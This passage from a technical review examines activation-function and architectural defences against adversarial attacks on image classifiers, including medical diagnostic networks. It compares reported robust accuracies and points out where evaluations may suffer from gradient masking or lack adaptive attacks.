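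JumpReLU returns zero for any value below a positive threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. Amini and colleagues tested a similar method on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, setting values near zero to exactly zero before each activation. At a moderate threshold, robust accuracy rose from 49.12% to 50.98%, and accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 84.59% to 84.06%. At the highest threshold, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell to 79.84%. A threshold can therefore slightly improve on adversarial training alone, but the gain was measured with gradient attacks, which a threshold may weaken because it removes part of the gradient.

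### Why smoothness might help

The slope of an ordinary ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero. According to Amini and colleagues, Cihang Xie and co-authors argued in 2020 that this jump makes it harder to generate good adversarial inputs during training. Replacing the ReLU with a smooth approximation improved robustness. Unlike k-WTA, a smooth activation gives the attacker a better gradient too, so the improvement is less likely to come from masking.

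The second derivative of an activation, σ″, measures how quickly its slope changes. The softplus function, for example, is

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(1 + e^{\alpha x}\right).$$

The second derivative of softplus is largest at zero, where it equals α/4. With α = 28, this maximum is 7, and the slope rises from 0.43 to 0.57 as *x* goes from −0.01 to 0.01. The slope of a ReLU goes from 0 to 1 over the same interval. As α grows, softplus becomes almost identical to a ReLU.

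GELU and Swish are two other smooth activations that resemble a ReLU but dip slightly below zero for some negative inputs. Amini and colleagues compared them with the ReLU in adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. *RCR-AF* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) made the same comparison. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. The first row uses only AutoAttack's two PGD attacks, which Amini and colleagues found to give almost the same result as the full set.

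| Source | ReLU | GELU | Swish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amini and colleagues | 47.77 | 49.12 | 48.54 |
| Yu and colleagues (2025) | 49.82 | 49.36 | 47.45 |
| Yu and colleagues (2026) | 51.37 | 51.69 | 48.08 |

Swish scored 0.8 points higher than the ReLU in one study and 2.4 and 3.3 points lower in the other two. GELU was slightly better than the ReLU twice and slightly worse once. Smoothness alone evidently does not determine which activation does better, and the rest of the training procedure can reverse the ranking.

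Amini and colleagues tried two versions of Swish whose shape the network adjusts during training. Both reached about 48.0%, 0.3 points above ReLU and 1.1 points below GELU.

### How much curvature?

Yu and colleagues (2026) try to explain such mixed results by the activation's maximum curvature, measured as the maximum of σ″. Too little curvature makes the activation nearly a straight line, which limits what the network can learn. They argue that too much curvature makes the minimum of the loss sharper with respect to the weights, and other researchers have linked sharp minima to poorer robustness on new images.

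Yu and colleagues tested three activation functions (softplus, an adjustable version of Swish and a more complicated one), each with α from 1 to 50. At a given α, the three performed quite differently. But when Yu and colleagues plotted robust accuracy against the maximum of σ″, the activation's second derivative, the three curves almost coincided up to about 15, and all peaked between 4 and 10. Accuracy peaked in the same range with a larger network, with two other methods of adversarial training and with CIFAR-100 photographs.

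With the maximum set to 7, the adjustable Swish scored 54.79% under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, against 51.37% for the ReLU. The other two functions scored 54.57% and 54.49%. The adjustable Swish also raised accuracy on unaltered photographs from 85.23% to 87.24%. Yu and colleagues trained each network only once, but three similar results and a smooth curve make it unlikely that the whole gain is luck. They did not run an adaptive attack.

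The curvature explanation is less convincing than the measurements. ELU has a maximum σ″ of 1.0 and scored 43.11%, while GELU has a maximum of 0.8 and scored 51.69%. Something other than curvature must account for most of that difference. Yu and colleagues measured the sharpness of the loss in networks with ordinary training, so their sharpness measurements don't show what happens during adversarial training.

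A change of scale raises a further problem. Each of the three functions satisfies

$$\sigma_\alpha(x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\sigma_1(\alpha x),$$

which is the kind of identity that allowed a network to undo a lower cap on a bounded ReLU. A network with α = 14 gives exactly the same answers as one with α = 1 whose weights are 14 times as large before the activation and 14 times as small after it. The best range of 4 to 10 therefore depends on the typical size of the values that reach the activation during training. A diagnostic network with different starting weights or a different way of normalising its layers could have a different best range.

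### A smooth activation with a cap

RCR-AF, the activation in the 2025 paper, combines smoothness with a limit on large values:

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(1 + e^{-\alpha x}\right) + x, \quad \text{with } x \text{ clipped to } \left[-\frac{\gamma}{\alpha}, \frac{\gamma}{\alpha}\right].$$

Yu and colleagues present RCR-AF as a new function, but without the clipping it is equal to softplus. They fixed γ at about 66.7, varied α from 5 to 50, and got the best result with α = 36. At that setting, RCR-AF is in effect a bounded ReLU with a cap of about 1.85 and a rounded corner at zero.

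This RCR-AF network scored 51.96% under AutoAttack, against 49.82% for ReLU and 49.36% for GELU. The RCR-AF figures come from single training runs and the ReLU and GELU figures from the best of three, which if anything favours ReLU and GELU. Yu and colleagues do not state the perturbation budget or report an adaptive attack.

They attribute the gain to the clipping, which lowers a bound on the network's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a family of functions can fit random labels. They argue partly that clipping reduces the activation's Lipschitz constant to 1/(1 + *e*^−γ), but with γ at 66.7 this is only about 10⁻²⁹ below 1.

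The experiment cannot show whether the cap helped, because raising α both lowers the cap and increases the curvature. At α = 36 the maximum of σ″ is 9, inside the range that the 2026 study later found to be best. That study used softplus without clipping and measured a gain of 3.2 points over the ReLU, more than the 2.1 points for RCR-AF. The training methods differed, so the gains are not strictly comparable, but neither study gives a reason to think the cap helped.

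### A comparison that used only FGSM

Dang and colleagues reached a very different conclusion about smooth activations. In their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, ReLU scored 67.96% and GELU only 38.25% at a budget of 8/255. But the attack was FGSM, and to disrupt it they added random noise to the test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1, about three times the attacker's budget. Reducing the learning rate during training lowered ReLU's score to 50.67% and raised softplus's from 49.72% to 58.86%, which put softplus ahead.

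One of their results looks like masking. After adversarial training with seven-step PGD, FGSM barely reduced the accuracy of the network with the bounded HardTanh activation, from 59.18% on unaltered photographs to 59.09%. In the same experiment, FGSM reduced the ReLU network's accuracy from 79.37% to 49.88%. The added noise may also have weakened the attack, and only a test with stronger attacks could separate the two causes.

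Dang and colleagues also studied federated learning, in which several clients train a shared network without pooling all their data. Hospitals might use it to keep their scans private. In some experiments the data was non-IID, meaning each client had a different mix of classes. When each of ten clients had photographs from only one class, the shared network was right 10.97% of the time, about chance, and 1.61% of the time under FGSM. Giving every client a small set of photographs from all ten classes raised these figures to 67.42% and 41.18%. All the federated networks used the ReLU, so these experiments don't show which activation works best with unevenly divided data.

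### Amplification and attenuation

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* presents a layer called A3 that rescales whole feature maps. A small learned component first sorts the maps into two groups. Let *s*₁ be the sum of the absolute values in all the maps, and *s*₂ the sum for the first group only. The layer then calculates

$$f = \frac{\ln(1 + s_2)}{\ln(1 + s_1)}.$$

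In attenuation mode, it multiplies the first group by 1 − *f* and the second by *f*. In amplification mode, it multiplies them by 1 + *f* and 2 − *f*. For example, if *s*₁ is 999 and *s*₂ is 99, then *f* is 2/3, so attenuation multiplies the groups by 1/3 and 2/3, and amplification multiplies them by 5/3 and 4/3.

The network uses amplification only during training, as an example of what to avoid. One extra loss penalises the network if the attenuated version does worse on adversarial inputs than the amplified version. Another pulls the attenuated logits for an adversarial input towards those for the original photograph and away from the amplified ones.

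The table gives accuracy in per cent for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. CAS and CIFS are earlier modules that suppress feature maps they identify as unreliable.

| Network | Unaltered | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 85.04 | 49.12 | 44.28 |
| With CAS | 82.45 | 50.02 | 43.40 |
| With CIFS | 80.62 | 51.30 | 43.65 |
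| With A3, switched off for the test | 85.11 | 51.56 | 46.72 |
| With A3 | 84.37 | 58.66 | 47.28 |

A3 appears to add 9.5 points under PGD but adds only 3.0 under AutoAttack, and 2.4 of those 3.0 remain when the layer is off. Most of the benefit that survives AutoAttack therefore comes from how the extra losses train the rest of the network. Switching the layer on adds 7.1 points under PGD but only 0.6 under AutoAttack, which suggests that it mainly interferes with PGD. CAS and CIFS do worse than A3, since both appear to help under PGD but leave the network weaker under AutoAttack than plain adversarial training does.

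The gain under AutoAttack was similar in a larger network, where accuracy rose from 48.18% to 51.62%. On the ResNet-18, the gain was smaller with two other forms of adversarial training, at 2.3 and 1.4 points.

The A3 paper reports none of the usual warning signs of masking, either under Square Attack or when the steps and the budget were varied. Those results are reassuring, but the paper does not test an attack designed for A3. An obvious one would build adversarial inputs with the layer switched off, or with its scaling factors held constant, and then try them on the complete network. The formula that sorts the maps also contains random noise, and if the noise stays on during testing, an attacker should average over it.

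### MeanSparse

MeanSparse needs no new training. Amini and colleagues take a network that has already had adversarial training, run the training images through it once, and record the mean μ and standard deviation *s* of each channel before every activation. They then insert a function that removes small variations around the mean:

$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} \mu, & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}} - \mu| \le \alpha s \\ a_{\text{in}}, & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

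If a channel has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and α is 0.25, the function changes every value from 0.45 to 0.55 to 0.50. Amini and colleagues reason that values near the mean are so common that they carry little information about the class, while an attacker can still exploit small shifts in them. If an attack moves a value from 0.50 to 0.54, the function removes the change. But if the attack moves a value from 0.54 to 0.56, the output jumps from 0.50 to 0.56, which is three times the original change.

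The table shows how adding MeanSparse affected the accuracy, in per cent, of networks at or near the top of RobustBench under AutoAttack. The attacks used the leaderboard's standard L∞ budgets of 8/255 for the two CIFAR sets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Photographs | Before | With MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.67 | 44.78 |
| ImageNet | 59.56 | 62.12 |

Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by less than 0.1 points in each case. According to their developers, these networks ranked first on RobustBench for all three sets in 2024, but the ranking changes as researchers submit new networks.

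The gradient is zero inside the flattened range, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks the gradient. They also tested an adversarially trained ResNet-18 against Square Attack, which does not use gradients. Accuracy under attack was 57.37% without MeanSparse and 60.30% with it, so the gain is not limited to gradient attacks.

The other check was an adaptive attack. It looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that maximises

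$$\text{CE}\big(f(x+\delta), y\big) - \lambda \sum_i \big\|m_i \odot (z_i - z_i^{\delta})\big\|,$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss, *z_i* and *z_i^δ* are the values that enter the *i*-th MeanSparse function before and after the perturbation, and *m_i* selects those that the function flattens for the original image. The attack therefore tries to avoid changes that MeanSparse would remove. It lowered accuracy from 53.89% under 50 steps of ordinary PGD to 53.56%, still two points above the 51.56% of the network without MeanSparse.

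However, this attack penalises every change to a flattened value, including one that pushes the value out of the flattened range and makes the output jump, which may be one of the most damaging changes available. Amini and colleagues do not report a BPDA attack that treats the function as if it passed every value through unchanged, or one that averages over nearby points like the attack on k-WTA. Either would be a harder test of whether the two points are real.

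### Compared with adversarial training

MeanSparse adds almost no robustness by itself. On a ResNet-18 with ordinary training, robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 was 0% without it and at most 0.01% with it. Adversarial training alone raised robust accuracy on the same architecture to 49.12%, and adding MeanSparse at a moderate setting raised it by another 1.25 points, to 50.37%.

The other gains are somewhat larger but of the same order of magnitude. All figures below are percentage accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 for adversarially trained networks.

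| Change | Network | Before | After | Gain | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swish with maximum σ″ of 7, replacing ReLU | ResNet-18 | 51.37 | 54.79 | 3.42 | None reported |
| A3 | ResNet-18 | 44.28 | 47.28 | 3.00 | None reported |
| RCR-AF, replacing ReLU | ResNet-18 | 49.82 | 51.96 | 2.14 | None reported |
| MeanSparse | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 1.57 | Tested on a ResNet-18 only |

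In the "before" column, the three ResNet-18 networks range from 44.28% to 51.37%, although they have the same basic design and all use the ReLU. They differ mainly in how their developers carried out adversarial training, and that choice seems to matter about twice as much as the best change to the activations.

These changes do have the advantage of needing few extra weights or little extra computation. In the A3 experiments, moving from a ResNet-18 to a network with four times as many weights raised AutoAttack accuracy by 3.9 points, while adding A3 to the ResNet-18 raised it by 3.0 points with about 2% more weights. MeanSparse needed a single pass through the training images, which took less than two minutes on CIFAR-10 and about an hour and a half on ImageNet.

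## What has been found with other architectural defences in diagnostic networks?

The survey by Dong and colleagues describes one medical defence that uses a bounded ReLU. In 2019, Vatian and co-authors used this activation in a network for CT and MRI scans and also trained the network on noisy and adversarial images. Dong and colleagues list random noise as the only test, so the study can't show how a bounded ReLU affects the network's response to adversarial attacks.

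Other researchers have replaced the activation function altogether, used fewer layers, or added new kinds of layers and detectors to diagnostic networks.

### Networks trained without gradients

A sign activation returns +1 for a positive value and −1 for a negative one. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. In a network of such units, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero and FGSM, PGD and CW cannot use it to decide how to change the image.

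Ordinary training needs a gradient too. Yang, Shih and Roshan (2022), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Based on Stochastic Descent Sign Activation Networks*, used stochastic coordinate descent instead. For a single unit, the method starts with random weights and repeats these steps:

1. Pick some of the weights and a sample of the training images at random.
2. Raise or lower each chosen weight by a small fixed amount.
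3. Choose the threshold that gives the lowest loss, trying the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring training images, and keep the change if it helps.

Yang and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with one hidden layer, from different random starts and took a majority vote. Each round of training adjusted the final unit and one randomly chosen hidden unit.

They tested the result with HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack that needs only the network's final answer. It starts from an image that the network already gets wrong and moves it towards the original, stopping just before the answer becomes correct. It then tries small random changes around that point. The changes that keep the answer wrong show which way the decision boundary runs, so the attack can move along it to a point closer to the original. The outcome is the distance between the final image and the original, as in Carlini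 and Wagner's test of the bounded ReLU.

Each image took several hours, so Yang and colleagues attacked only five from each of three collections: brain MRI slices with and without a tumour, children's chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, and two tissue types from slides of bowel cancer. The table gives the average Euclidean distance. (Some of the printed averages do not match the figures for the individual images, so these are recalculated.)

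| Classifier | Brain MRI | Chest X-ray | Bowel tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign network, trained to minimise the number of errors | 9.9 | 9.3 | 23.1 |
| Sign network, cross-entropy loss | 13.9 | 14.8 | 29.7 |
| Sign network, cross-entropy loss, two-valued weights | 12.2 | 12.5 | 33.4 |
| Similar network with sigmoids | 4.7 | 13.6 | 8.5 |
| LeNet, a small convolutional network | 9.0 | 3.2 | 22.8 |
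| ResNet18 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 23.1 |

On X-rays, it took about 28 times as much distortion to fool the best sign network as to fool a ResNet18. But the sigmoid network, which has an ordinary gradient, did nearly as well as the sign network, so most of that advantage seems to come from using a small, simple network. On MRI and bowel tissue, the sign networks took two to four times as much distortion to fool as the sigmoid network, which is better evidence that the sign activation itself helps.

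These distances are upper limits, because HopSkipJump does not necessarily find the nearest adversarial input. If each X-ray pixel is one number between 0 and 1, a distance of 14.8 is a typical change of 39 grey levels per pixel, which is so large that the attack may well have missed a closer adversarial input. An attacker who knows the design could use BPDA, replacing each sign function with a sigmoid when calculating the gradient. Yang and colleagues did not report such an attack.

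The sign networks correctly classified 85% to 89% of the adversarial inputs built for the other classifiers, while ResNet18 managed only 39%. This comparison is biased towards the sign networks, because an image that fools ResNet18 on MRI or X-rays barely differs from the original, so most other classifiers will still classify it correctly. ResNet18, however, is tested on the heavily distorted images made for the sign networks. The percentages are also consistent with each classifier having been tested on 27 images or fewer.

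The related paper *Accurate and adversarially robust classification of medical images and ECG time-series*, by Yang, Yang and colleagues, repeats most of the X-ray and tissue distances, so it is not an independent check. It also adds two sets of heart recordings. On one, the cross-entropy sign network was less accurate than a convolutional network on unaltered recordings (93.3% compared with 99.6%) and no harder to fool (both needed a distortion of 0.10). On the other, fooling it took a distortion of 0.39, compared with 0.22 for the convolutional network, and it was only 3.3 points less accurate. On chest X-rays, it was three points less accurate than ResNet18.

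### Does a smaller network resist attacks better?

Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) directly tested the effect of network size in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*. They trained a plain five-layer convolutional network and four ResNets on children's chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal cross-sections (OCT scans). All five networks were about equally accurate on unaltered images. The table gives their percentage accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, averaged over ten training runs. The perturbation limits appear to be in grey levels.

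| Images | Budget | Five-layer | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 1 | 88.4 | 15.1 | 7.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Skin | 0.1 | 92.6 | 53.3 | 38.2 | 41.8 | 43.6 |
| Retinal OCT | 2 | 78.4 | 55.9 | 35.2 | 38.0 | 36.1 |

The gap between the best and worst networks was widest at these budgets, so it would be smaller at others. Even so, 88% against 1% is a big difference for networks with no defence.

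Gradient masking probably doesn't explain all of it. The attack aimed for the class that the network considered least likely. With two classes this is simply the wrong one, and the loss for that target keeps a usable gradient even when the network is very confident. HopSkipJump, which uses no gradient, also found small networks much harder to fool than ResNet18 on the same kind of X-ray. (On bowel tissue, though, the small sigmoid network was the easiest to fool.)

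It is less certain that size is the reason. From ResNet-20 to ResNet-50, accuracy on skin and OCT images stayed about the same or rose slightly. The big gap is between the ResNets and the five-layer network, which also differs in having no shortcuts, using large 7 × 7 filters and max-pooling after every layer. Going by its description, its filters contain about 8.5 million weights, quite possibly more than the whole ResNet-8, so "smaller" here mostly means having fewer layers.

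Adversarial training changed the networks' robustness ranking. On X-rays, with a budget of 10, ResNet-8 kept 82.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 61.1%. On OCT scans, with a budget of 4, ResNet-50 did best with 68.0% and ResNet-8 worst with 47.3%. Rodriguez and colleagues did not include the five-layer network in this test. They suggest that the network with the highest accuracy on unaltered images will usually be the most robust after adversarial training, but that if the networks are about equally accurate, the simplest one will be the most robust.

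Dong and colleagues ran a stronger test of the same question. They adversarially trained a large Wide-ResNet and MobileNetV2, a small network designed for mobile devices, then attacked both using AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255. The Wide-ResNet kept 41.5% accuracy on retinal photographs and 31.8% on skin photographs, compared with 24.2% and 23.2% for MobileNetV2. Without adversarial training, both networks had zero accuracy on both sets under PGD.

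The medical results are broadly consistent with those on ordinary photographs, where larger networks also tend to gain more from adversarial training, as in the A3 experiments on CIFAR-10. The five-layer network had its advantage when networks were undefended and perturbation budgets were very small. Rodriguez and colleagues advise medical teams without security expertise to choose the smallest network that is accurate enough. This takes little effort, but it would be unwise to rely on it against a budget like the 5/255 in the breast ultrasound study.

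### Radial-basis-function layers

An ordinary convolution responds more strongly the further its input moves in one direction. A radial-basis-function unit responds most strongly when its input is close to a learned centre, and fades to nothing further away. In 2019, Asgari Taghanaki, Abhishek and colleagues, in *A Kernelized Manifold Mapping to Diminish the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations*, added layers of such units to convolutional networks. If *f* is the list of channel values at one position in the feature maps, unit *k* computes

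$$\varphi_k(f) = \exp\Big(-\beta_k\,(f - c_k)^{\top}\,\Psi^{-1}\,(f - c_k)\Big).$$

Here *c_k* is the centre and β_k sets how quickly the response fades. The matrix Ψ determines how much each channel, and each combination of channels, counts towards the distance. Training adjusts all three.

With a single channel and β and Ψ both equal to 1, a value 0.5 away from the centre gives a response of 0.78. A value 4 away gives about 0.0000001, and moving it 0.1 closer still leaves the response below 0.000001. A small perturbation far from the centre therefore has almost no effect on the unit's response, but the gradient there is also almost zero, much like the gradient above the cap of a bounded ReLU.

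The layer passes on the ordinary channel values alongside its own outputs, so a perturbation can still travel through the ordinary values.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues added these layers to an Inception-ResNet-v2 that separated chest X-rays with and without signs of disease. The layers raised accuracy on 200 test images from 0% to 65% under five steps of BIM, a many-step version of FGSM, and left accuracy on unaltered X-rays at 74%. Noise training, the other half of the 2017 bounded ReLU defence, left accuracy under the same attack at 0%. The paper does not state the perturbation budget for the X-rays. As in the pooling study, always answering "no finding" would have scored 53.5%.

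In a second medical test, the network outlined skin lesions on 150 photographs. After 30 steps of an attack designed for such networks, the Dice score of an ordinary U-Net fell from 0.774 to 0.440. With the new layers, it fell from 0.778 to 0.725. In a V-Net, another common design, adversarial training gave a slightly higher score under attack than the new layers did (0.711 against 0.694).

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues checked for most of the usual signs of gradient masking. On MNIST digits, many-step attacks lowered accuracy more than FGSM did, as they should if gradients are not masked, and larger perturbation budgets also lowered it more. The lowest accuracy they measured was 64.25%, under ten steps of an attack with momentum and a budget of 0.3.

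Croce and Hein then ran AutoAttack on a digit network with these layers, at the same budget, and its accuracy fell to 0.00%. The version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 30.50%, but the version with the DLR loss reduced it to zero, as did Square Attack. The layers had kept the earlier attacks from finding adversarial inputs but had not removed those inputs.

The original results already suggested that the CW attack had failed, as with the bounded ReLU. The network scored 98.79% under the attack, almost the same as on unaltered digits, even though CW normally has no limit on how much it can change an image.

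Croce and Hein did not test the X-ray network. But its 65% figure comes from five steps of BIM, which did less damage on digits than the momentum attack. The collapse on digits leaves little reason to trust the X-ray figure without a stronger test.

### Detecting attacks in the early layers

*Medical Aegis* (Yao, He and Zhou, 2021) describes a system meant to detect and reject adversarial inputs. The system leaves the diagnostic network unchanged and adds two parts. The "Cushion" compresses each image as a JPEG before it enters the network. The "Shield" is a set of small detectors, one for each diagnosis, that use the values in several of the network's layers to classify the image as genuine or adversarial.

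They chose this design after measuring how far an attack can move the values in each layer. On retinal photographs, an attack with a budget of 4/256 could raise the average value by 7% in an early layer of a ResNet-50 and by 481% in the layer just before the final one. A bounded ReLU or a drop-max layer should prevent this growth. JPEG compression at a quality setting of 70 reduced the 481% increase to 54%, even though the attack used BPDA to get around the compression.

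Yao and colleagues concluded that an attacker can easily fake the values in late layers but leaves traces in early ones. They trained detectors on adversarial inputs built with PGD to fool those detectors.

Of the architectural and detection studies described here, this one used the most serious adaptive attack. The attacker knew every weight in the network and the detectors, and used BPDA for the compression. The attacker tried to fool the network and the detector at the same time, using 100 steps and a budget of 16/256. The table gives the detector's AUROC in per cent.

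| Images | Network | Shield alone | Shield and Cushion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | ResNet-50 | 90.6 | 99.1 |
| Retinal photographs | VGG-16 | 92.0 | 100 |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet-50 | 90.2 | 100 |
| Chest X-rays | VGG-16 | 91.0 | 99.7 |

These numbers measure how well the system separates altered scans from genuine ones, not its robust accuracy, and someone still has to diagnose the rejected scans. Yao and colleagues also report how many attacks the detector catches when it rejects 10% of genuine scans, which would create a lot of extra work for a busy clinic.

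On retinal photographs, a standard CW attack that ignored the detector reduced the full system's AUROC to 92.3% with ResNet-50 and 93.6% with VGG-16, which is lower than it was under the adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the system. The two attacks limited the perturbation in different ways, so the comparison is not exact. Yao and colleagues suspect that the detector had specialised too much in adaptive attacks. The adaptive attack may also have been weak, because it combined fooling the classifier and evading the detector in a single loss, and progress on one can come at the expense of the other.

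### Adversarial training on medical images

Dong and colleagues used AutoAttack to test adversarial training on two public collections, one of retinal photographs showing different grades of diabetic eye disease and one of skin photographs. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-18 on unaltered images and under attack at two perturbation budgets.

| Task | Training | Unaltered | 1/255 | 8/255 |
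|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, two classes | Ordinary | 71.3 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| Retina, two classes | Adversarial | 58.8 | 57.5 | 42.1 |
| Retina, four classes | Ordinary | 50.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Retina, four classes | Adversarial | 46.7 | 45.8 | 28.3 |
| Skin, two classes | Ordinary | 64.9 | 36.9 | 1.6 |
| Skin, two classes | Adversarial | 61.2 | 57.9 | 34.8 |
| Skin, three classes | Ordinary | 60.0 | 8.5 | 0.1 |
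| Skin, three classes | Adversarial | 52.0 | 47.9 | 20.9 |

Adversarial training almost removed the effect of a one-level perturbation on the retinal photographs. Its results at 8/255 were also stable across attacks. AutoAttack lowered them by less than two points compared with PGD, while it took the radial-basis-function network from 64.25% to zero. (Three of the four tasks have too few classes for AutoAttack's standard version, so Dong and colleagues must have adapted it.)

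Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 3 to 13 points. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the two-class networks were right less than half the time, which is worse than always giving the more common answer. Adversarial training is the best-supported defence here, but a clinic could not rely on the resulting networks under a strong attack.

Other teams found similar drops in accuracy on unaltered images. On the chest X-rays that Rodriguez and colleagues used, adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 96.9% to 89.9% and a ResNet-32's from 97.4% to 84.9%.

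Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, tried to avoid this cost with a small change to the network. Batch normalisation is a standard layer that rescales each channel by the average and spread of its values, then applies a learned scale and shift. Han and colleagues reasoned that unaltered and adversarial images need different settings, so they gave the network two sets of these layers. All other weights θ are shared:

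$$\min_{\theta,\gamma,\gamma'}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,\gamma;x,y) + \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\gamma';x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Unaltered images pass through the layers with settings γ, and adversarial images through those with settings γ′.

Adversarial training with a single set of normalisation layers clearly lowered the AUROC on knee MRI and lung CT. The drop was smaller on 191,027 chest X-rays, which fits the argument that adversarial training needs a lot of data. Han and colleagues found no significant difference between adversarial training with two sets and ordinary training on any of the three datasets. On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the network was slightly worse than an ordinary one at recognising some conditions, such as an enlarged heart.

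A hospital, however, does not know which scans someone has altered, so it has to send all of them through the same layers. If it uses the layers for unaltered images, it gets the good accuracy, but an attacker can target layers that never saw an adversarial input during training. If it uses the layers for adversarial images, it probably gains robustness but loses accuracy, as usual. Han and colleagues' robustness curve appears to come from a network with ordinary adversarial training, tested with PGD. They do not show that one setting provides both accuracy and robustness.

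Adversarial training also gave more useful maps of the pixels that influenced the network's answer, which may matter more to doctors. Six radiologists rated the maps from 0 (useless) to 5 (pointing clearly to the disease). On chest X-rays, the average rating was 0.57 for ordinary training, 2.20 for adversarial training and 2.69 for adversarial training with the second set of normalisation layers.

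### How often do medical defences face strong attacks?

Dong and colleagues list about 70 medical defences published from 2018 to 2024, together with the attacks used to test them. Five were tested against AutoAttack, and seven against only FGSM. Of the 19 that changed the network's architecture or processed its internal values, three were tested against AutoAttack and one more against two of its four attacks, FAB and Square Attack. The list does not record whether any of the attacks were adaptive.

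Computing time is not a good reason to skip AutoAttack. On a single graphics processor, Dong and colleagues ran it in about 12 minutes on the retinal photographs and 24 minutes on the skin photographs, compared with 23 and 40 seconds for PGD.
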